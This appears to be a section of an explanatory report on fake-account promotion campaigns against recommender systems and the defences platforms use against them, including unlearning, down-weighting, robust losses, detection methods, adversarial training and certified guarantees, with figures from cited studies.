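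The *ERASE* benchmark tested seven unlearning methods on spam that made up 1 per cent of the training data. The recommenders predicted the next item in a session or a shopping basket. On one shopping dataset, the best method came within 0.02 per cent of the accuracy of full retraining, while another lost 99.9 per cent of it. On a music dataset, even the best method was 4.6 per cent less accurate than full retraining. But a promoted item can keep its extra exposure even when accuracy over all recommendations looks normal.

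Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, measured the target's exposure directly. Their recommender generates a short code for the next item, and related items share parts of their codes. Fake users again made up 1 per cent, and each campaign promoted one product. The table gives the share of top-ten lists that contained the target after full retraining without the fake users. The other columns show how many percentage points exposure was from that level.

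| Amazon dataset | Exposure after full retraining | Distance before removal | Distance after fine-tuning | Distance after the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.07% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sports | 0.14% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Toys | 0.07% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train on the genuine data alone. It removed little of the promotion on Beauty and left exposure even further from the retrained level on the other two datasets. These distances are too large to come from overcorrection, since exposure cannot fall below zero, so the target must still have been overexposed on average. The gradient rule for w suggests a reason. Genuine data that hardly mention the target provide little force to move it back. (The rule was derived for matrix factorisation, so this is only an analogy.)

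The new method lowers the probability that the model assigns to the target after the fake users' histories, while protecting similar products. It kept more than 95 per cent of the retrained model's accuracy. However, the distances between its exposure of the target and the retrained model's are almost equal to the retrained model's exposure itself, as would be expected if the target had disappeared from nearly every list. A cruder method that destroyed the recommender's accuracy reached the same distances. If so, a product with genuine customers would lose the recommendations it had earned as well as those it gained from the fake users.

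### The same campaign on another model

A platform may also replace its model, and a group often doesn't know which model the platform uses. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested how well one set of fake profiles works on different recommenders. It used an existing method to design the profiles to promote five random films from MovieLens-1M on weighted matrix factorisation, the click-based model from Hu and colleagues. After each recommender was trained on the same data, the targets' top-ten hit ratio increased as follows.

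| Recommender | Increase over no campaign |
|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | 32% |
| Matrix factorisation trained with BPR | 16% |
| LightGCN | 22% |
| SGL (another graph-based model) | 18% |

The campaign helped on every model, but it lost between a third and a half of its relative effect when moved to a different one. In the second row, both models score items by inner products and differ mainly in how they learn the vectors. A formula derived for one training rule can therefore predict the direction of the effect correctly for another and still get its size wrong by a factor of two.

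The difference between models can be much larger. In the *CoSimRec* simulations, the same campaign on LastFM music data gave its targets an extra 26 per cent of slots with one version of matrix factorisation but only 1.5 per cent with the BPR version. The effect was small with both versions on news and film data.

Changing the dataset can even reverse the result. In *RecAD*, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) retrained a recommender after adding fake profiles that gave high ratings to the target and to other items in its category. The target's top-ten hit ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.69 per cent on MovieLens and from zero to 3.97 per cent on Amazon games, but fell from 1.14 to 0.57 per cent on Yelp reviews.

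The sign condition allows a fall like this if the alignment is negative. But the profiles also promoted rival items in the same category, which could have pushed the target off people's lists even if its score rose. The results also don't include the spread across repeated fits, so chance may explain part of the difference. Telling these explanations apart would require both the target's scores and its list positions from several matched fits with and without the fake profiles.

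## What changes when the platform filters or discounts the group

A platform that suspects a group doesn't have to delete its accounts. It can count their interactions for less, by multiplying each squared error by a weight w between 0 and 1. An interaction with weight w adds w xxᵀ to the item's information matrix and w r x to the right-hand side of the least-squares equation, so the total weight W = Σ w takes the place of m:

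**v̂ − v = [W (r − x·v) / (1 + Ws)] A⁻¹x.**

The group's own score now moves the fraction Ws/(1 + Ws) of the way to its rating. Because this fraction levels off as Ws grows, discounting has little effect on a strong group. At ms = 10, the score moves 91 per cent of the way without discounting and 83 per cent if the platform halves every weight. To halve the effect, the platform would have to cut each weight to 1/(2 + ms), which is a twelfth when ms = 10.

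Halving the weights removes 48 per cent of a weak group's effect at ms = 0.1, compared with 8 per cent of a strong group's at ms = 10. The same discount therefore reduces the influence of a handful of genuine fans by a much larger proportion than that of a large campaign.

If the members are identical, W changes the size of the shift but not its direction, so discounting can't change whether average predicted relevance rises or falls. With a mixed group it can. Let Ω be the diagonal matrix of the members' weights. The general formula becomes

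v̂ − v = A⁻¹X (Ω⁻¹ + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹ (y − Xᵀv).

In an earlier example, two members at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) raised the average for outsiders with ū = (1, −0.5) by 0.52. If the platform filters out only the second member, the first one alone lowers that average by 0.41. Filtering out half of a mixed group can reverse a campaign's effect instead of shrinking it.

### Weights, caps and penalties compared

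Besides lowering W, a platform can cap the residual or raise the regularisation weight λ. The next table applies each of these changes to the running example, in which four existing raters at (1, 0) gave the item −1 and the group at (0.6, 0.8) gives it +2. Before the campaign, the item scores −0.80 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1).

| Platform's response | Score at (0, 1), 3 members | Score at (0, 1), 10 members | Score at (1, 0), 3 members | Score at (1, 0), 10 members |
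|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 2.44 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Halves the group's total weight | 1.44 | 2.18 | −0.58 | −0.47 |
| Caps every residual at 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.33 | −0.62 | −0.25 |
| Raises λ from 1 to 4 | 0.85 | 1.51 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

Removing half of a group of identical accounts has the same effect as halving their weights, so the second row covers both. Even if the platform finds nine of the ten accounts, the last one still closes 42 per cent of the gap between the group's predicted score and its rating, compared with 88 per cent for all ten. Filtering also harms any genuine fans the platform removes by mistake. If it deletes their whole histories, people with similar tastes lose the evidence those histories provided about other items.

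The Huber loss caps how hard each rating can pull on the item's vector. It is quadratic for residuals up to a limit c and linear beyond it, so no rating pulls harder than one with residual c. *Toward Implicit Sample Noise Modeling* (2016) credits Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl with using Huber's estimator to weight ratings in 2007. As long as the cap still applies to the group's ratings after the fit, the shift is m c A⁻¹x, however extreme the group's rating is.

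But a large group can avoid the cap by moving the item's vector. An uncapped fit leaves each member with a residual of (r − x·v)/(1 + ms), which for ten members is 0.31, below the limit of 0.5. After the move, the four existing raters have residuals above 0.5, so the cap limits their influence instead of the group's. The item's score at (1, 0) therefore ends up further from their rating of −1 than it would without a cap.

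Capping reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary data. *Robust Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2016) compared the two losses on MovieLens ratings and found only a slightly higher test error with the Huber loss. However, when someone sincerely loves a film that the model predicted they would hate, their rating has a large residual, so the cap limits the influence of the most informative rating they could give.

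Nevertheless, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) prefer a robust loss to filtering in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*. Standard outlier tests assume continuous data, and on a five-star scale they can discard a whole category, such as all the one-star ratings. In the study's Yahoo! Music data, one star was the most common rating when people chose their own songs, and five stars came second. Archimbaud and colleagues also cite Adamopoulos's (2024) warning that removing suspect reviews or profiles before training can do lasting harm.

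Raising λ doesn't require the platform to identify suspicious users, because it shrinks every item's response to every group. It also makes predictions from honest ratings less accurate. With λ = 4, the item scores −0.50 for the existing raters even before the campaign, though they rated it −1. The effect is greatest for weak tastes. In the earlier 16-item example, a campaign lifted a niche item's singular value to 3.66, so raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would erase that taste again.

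A higher λ can change which users the campaign raises predicted relevance for. As λ grows, A⁻¹x turns towards x, because the penalty comes to outweigh the existing raters' contribution to A. For outsiders with ū = (1, −0.5), the running example's campaign lowers average predicted relevance when λ is below 8, leaves it unchanged at 8, and raises it when λ is above 8.

### Detection by item-vector shift

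Discounts and removals require a suspect. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, look for one in the shift itself. Their method checks each block of new ratings before the platform trains on it:

1. Collect 20 to 25 trusted ratings of the item from each cluster of users, and compute the item's vector from them.
2. Pick one cluster at random as a reference, and measure the distance between its mean user vector and the item's vector.
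3. When a block of new ratings arrives, compute where it would move the item, with the user vectors fixed.
4. Measure the distance to the reference cluster again. If it has grown by more than a threshold (0.07 in the experiments), leave the block out of training. Otherwise keep it.

The accounts stay on the platform and still receive recommendations. The method relies on each additional honest rating moving an item's vector less. In the 943-person MovieLens data, the vector had nearly stopped moving after about 100 ratings. A block of ratings from users whose tastes the vector does not yet reflect has a large residual and moves it again.

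The main tests used two MovieLens datasets and a dense subset of the Netflix data, with fake accounts equal to 5 per cent of users. When the fake profiles copied mean ratings, overall or within one cluster, the method detected every block. When they used less information about genuine users, it detected 84 to 100 per cent.

On the two MovieLens datasets, the method caught all the standard campaigns while wrongly discarding fewer than 10 per cent of genuine blocks. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught about 80 or 60 per cent of the campaigns built to be less conspicuous, depending on the type. Catching nearly all of them required discarding about 35 per cent of genuine blocks.

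Even a 10 per cent false-positive rate is high if campaigns are rare. If one block in a hundred is a campaign, the method would discard it and about ten of the 99 honest blocks, so about ten of every eleven discarded blocks would be honest.

The method failed when fake accounts made up less than 1 per cent of users. Shams and Leith consider this acceptable because a group too small to move the item can't promote it much. That is reasonable for predicted ratings, but less so for recommendation lists. *IndirectAD* increased some targets' exposure with 0.05 per cent of accounts, though it used click data and different models.

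For a new item, Shams and Leith propose that the platform ignore unprompted ratings until it has collected trusted ones from critics or randomly chosen users. This protects the item when its vector is easiest to move, but it also excludes ratings from a new artist's first fans when those ratings would be most informative.

### Detection by what the items are

Item-vector detection uses only numbers, but a newer approach also checks whether the items in an account's history make sense together. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first flags accounts that closely resemble another account or that interact with an unusually large share of unpopular items. It then uses a language model to assess, from the titles and descriptions of all the items in each flagged account's history, whether a real person would have chosen them.

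The final version uses a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on labelled examples. The reward penalises missing a fake account more than flagging a genuine user. Each test campaign promoted five items, with one fake account for every hundred genuine users. The table gives averages over six kinds of campaign.

| Dataset | Fakes caught, larger model without special training | Genuine users flagged | Fakes caught, trained small model | Genuine users flagged |
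|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 92.7% | 0.72% | 100% | 0.07% |
| MIND (news) | 86.1% | 0.97% | 99.4% | 0.24% |
| Amazon clothing | 91.6% | 2.29% | 99.7% | 0.51% |

The trained detector also caught 97 to 100 per cent of fake accounts from two kinds of campaign not in its training data. One older detector in the comparison, which checks only for unusual similarity between accounts, flagged over 40 per cent of genuine users on the news data.

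These false-alarm rates are very low, but genuine users outnumber fakes by a hundred to one. A rate of 0.51 per cent on the clothing data therefore means that about a third of flagged accounts are genuine. On MovieLens, about 7 per cent of flagged accounts are genuine.

Removing the flagged accounts had little effect on overall accuracy. On the clothing data, the share of users whose top 50 contained an item they later chose was 2.57 per cent without a campaign, 2.47 per cent with one, and 2.55 per cent after filtering. On the news data, this share fell slightly after filtering. Since the campaigns had barely changed accuracy, these figures are a poor measure of how much promotion the filter prevented.

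Reading the items in a user's history is better for fans than counting them. The fans of an obscure singer resemble one another and play unpopular songs, so the initial screen could easily flag them. The language model may then clear them because their histories are coherent. For the same reason, it should also clear a real person who was paid to play the song.

### Adversarial training

Instead of looking for suspects, adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its vectors. At each step, the procedure finds the change in the user and item vectors, no longer than ε, that increases the training loss most. It then updates the model to reduce a combined loss:

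loss at the current vectors + β × loss at the changed vectors.

The constant β sets how much the worst case counts. The older version of the method uses the same ε for every user. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues analysed it with the one-item averaging model described earlier and proposed PamaCF, a version in which ε depends on the user.

They prove that, after the same amount of ordinary training, one more adversarial round leaves a lower chance of predicting the wrong sign for a genuine user than one more ordinary round does. This holds with or without fake accounts, provided that ε is below a limit and the users' vectors aren't too scattered. The limit is proportional to the length of the user's own vector or the central user vector, whichever is shorter. Below this limit, a larger ε improves the guaranteed gain, which is the argument for giving users with long vectors a larger ε.

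Part of the theoretical advantage has little to do with worst cases. In the bounds, the gain grows with the factor

(1 + β) / (1 − ηβε/‖u‖),

where η is the learning rate. With ε = 0 there are no changes to withstand, yet the factor is still 1 + β, because counting the loss twice amounts to taking a longer training step. The theorems compare the two methods after equal numbers of rounds, so they don't show that adversarial training would still be ahead once both had finished.

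PamaCF sets each user's ε by multiplying a common value ρ by a number between 0 and 1. This number rises with the length of the user's vector relative to the average length. A user with a vector of average length gets 0.5ρ, and one with a vector twice as long gets about 0.73ρ.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on the Gowalla check-in data, Yelp reviews and MIND news. It raised recall in lists of 20 by an average of 13.84 per cent over plain matrix factorisation, and reduced the campaigns' success by an average of 44.92 per cent relative to the best alternative. Detection-based defences did worse partly because they misclassified genuine users.

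The effects were small in absolute terms. On Gowalla, four kinds of campaign put their targets on 0.12 to 0.25 per cent of top-50 lists without a defence, and on 0.02 to 0.08 per cent with PamaCF. A list of 50 random items would include any given item 0.12 per cent of the time. For two of the campaigns, every other defence tested left the target with more exposure than no defence, so the "best alternative" to PamaCF was the undefended model.

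Later results are less favourable. In the MovieLens-1M experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, PamaCF was the best of three defences in all twelve comparisons but removed only 11 to 39 per cent of the campaigns' effect.

### Penalties at the ranking stage

A platform can also leave the vectors alone and subtract a penalty from the target's score when it ranks items. An outsider then sees the target only if the campaign closes the original gap plus the penalty. For the user at (0, 1) in the running example, whose gap was 1.5, a penalty of 1.0 raises the number of members needed from two to thirteen. With a penalty of 1.3, no number is enough, because the effect of adding members levels off. The same levelling-off protects a strong group against discounts.

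In the *CoSimRec* simulations, Li and colleagues tested several such penalties on news, film and music data. They used two recommenders, neither of which was plain matrix factorisation. One ranks items by popularity, and the other combines popularity with personal match and other signals.

| What the penalty or adjustment responds to | Effect on the target's share of slots |
|---|---|
| Many accounts acting on an item at the same time | Fell in all six settings |
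| High overall activity on an item | Varied widely |
| Items with similar content | Rose on average |
| Lack of variety in the list | Rose on average |
| Low credibility, taken from the simulation's own labels | Fell, by over 98% in some settings |

Penalising similar content or adding variety can backfire by lowering the scores of the target's competitors but not the target's own. The credibility penalty is a best case rather than a usable defence because it relied on the simulation's labels for which items were targets. The timing penalty didn't need those labels, but it was simulated as if the platform could measure synchronised activity without error.

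Timing is also a poor test of whether users are honest. Li and colleagues note that fans, civic movements and people responding to an emergency all act together. They recommend graded measures, such as slowing an item's rise or requiring further evidence, instead of automatic suppression.

### What a certificate guarantees

Groups that adapt to a defence can weaken it, so tests on fixed behaviour overstate its protection. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, therefore looked for a guarantee that holds whatever the fake accounts do. PORE can use any recommender, whereas Yan and Van Roy's bound on average distortion, another such guarantee, covers only linear methods.

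The defense by Jia and colleagues trains many copies of the recommender, each on a small random set of users. Each copy votes for items to recommend to the users in its set, and a user's final list contains the items with the most votes. If there are few fake accounts, many of the sets contain none, so the fake accounts can't change those copies' votes. Jia and colleagues use the margin between the votes to calculate a number r for each user, such that at least r of the N items on the user's original list remain after any campaign with up to e fake accounts.

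In the main experiments on MovieLens 100K, each of 100,000 copies used 200 of the 943 users. One fake account would appear in about 21 per cent of these sets, and at least one of ten fake accounts would appear in about 91 per cent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows, and r can fall to zero. Smaller sets strengthen the guarantee but make the recommendations less accurate. With suitable set sizes, accuracy changed little. The share of top-ten items that users had rated went from 0.350 to 0.352 for BPR on MovieLens 100K, and from 0.270 to 0.263 for an item-based method on MovieLens-1M.

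The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) explains that certificates are hard to obtain for recommenders because the usual technique adds random noise to the input, and interactions are discrete. Deleting data at random avoids this problem. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) deletes both whole users and individual ratings, which helps if each fake account can rate only a few items. For example, if the method drops each user with probability 0.9, it has a 35 per cent chance of removing every rating from ten fake accounts. If it also drops each remaining rating with probability 0.9, and each fake account has only five, that chance rises to 66 per cent.

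Neither certificate limits the promotion of a target item. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of every user's ten recommendations survive, the target could still take the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many people see a target.

The PORE guarantee also assumes that the group consists of new accounts and that existing users' ratings stay the same, so it doesn't directly cover fans who add the target item to their existing histories.

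### When the group moves a safety threshold

Some defences give a group something new to influence. De Toni and colleagues studied a recommender that uses "Not Interested" clicks to limit unwanted content. It estimates the risk that a user will reject each item, then hides items whose risk exceeds a threshold. The platform uses a calibration group of Q users to set one threshold for everybody, so that the expected share of unwanted items on a list stays below a chosen limit α. It replaces hidden items with ones the user has seen before and not rejected.

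The experiments keep the recommender fixed and recalculate only the threshold. No item vector moves, so the alignment between the group and the outsiders doesn't matter. If K of the Q calibration users belong to the group, and the share of recommendations they reject is ρ, then De Toni and colleagues prove that

expected risk for everyone else ≤ max(0, α − ρK/(Q + 1)).

If the platform allows 2 per cent unwanted items, and a group making up 1 per cent of the calibration users rejects everything, the limit for everyone else falls to about 1 per cent. Other users then see less unwanted content only because the platform hides more of everything.

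In tests with data from the video platform Kuaishou, a group of about 40 people (1 per cent of the calibration users) reduced other users' ranking quality by up to 20 per cent. Ranking quality was measured by nDCG, which is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of a list. This result is a worst case, because the group needed to know the platform's internal risk scores. Without that knowledge, groups had little effect until they rejected about a tenth of the videos they saw. In the most extreme case, 80 per cent of what other users received was content they had already seen.

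The group could not use its clicks to suppress a chosen category of videos. De Toni and colleagues compared a group that rejected one popular category with a group that rejected the same number of videos at random. The category got about the same exposure in both cases, because the threshold depends on how many recommendations people reject, not which ones. The result relies on the recommender staying fixed. If the platform also trained its item vectors on these clicks, rejecting a video could lower that video's scores in particular.

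Their remedy is to calculate each user's threshold separately, from that user's own clicks, so that a group's rejections change only its own members' recommendations. Against the strongest strategy, this raised other users' nDCG by up to 0.3 compared with the shared threshold and nearly eliminated the repeated videos.

The drawback is that each user needs enough history. The calibration rule adds a safety margin of 1/(Q + 1), where Q is now the number of observations for that user, so a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 observations, even for someone who has never rejected anything. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users on a default setting, perhaps borrowed from similar users.

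The shared threshold would respond in the same way to a few people who reject many items in good faith. Individual thresholds handle both cases, so the platform does not have to tell them apart.

### When the data cannot show who is honest

Most of the other defences do require that decision, at least implicitly. Interaction data doesn't record motive, so if an honest campaign and a fraudulent one produce the same interactions, a detector that uses nothing else must either penalise both or let both through.

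When honest and fraudulent campaigns are similar but not identical, a standard result in statistics limits how well any detector can tell them apart. Let p be the probability of a given set of interactions under honest campaigns, q its probability under fraudulent ones, and T half the sum of |p − q| over all possible sets. The share of honest campaigns a detector flags and the share of fraudulent ones it misses add up to at least 1 − T. If T is 0.6, for example, a detector that misses 10 per cent of fraudulent campaigns must flag at least 30 per cent of honest ones.

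The published false-alarm rates don't measure how often filters flag organised fans, whose ratings arrive together, agree with one another and depart from the model's predictions, much as fake ratings do. Shams and Leith generated their genuine blocks by drawing ratings from the usual pattern for each cluster, so those blocks represent ordinary people who happen to rate the same film. *SemanticShield* counted everyone in the original datasets as genuine. Neither test included a labelled set of organised fans.

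Evidence from outside the table of interactions can help, such as payment records or signs that one person controls many accounts. But it doesn't settle every case. Even if a platform knows that real, unpaid fans played a song on mute all night, it still has to decide whether those plays should count.

Graded discounts let the platform avoid an all-or-nothing decision, but they weaken honest and fraudulent campaigns equally. If the platform gives each of the ten members in the running example a weight of 0.1, the group closes 42 per cent of the gap instead of 88 per cent, so either kind of campaign keeps about half its effect.
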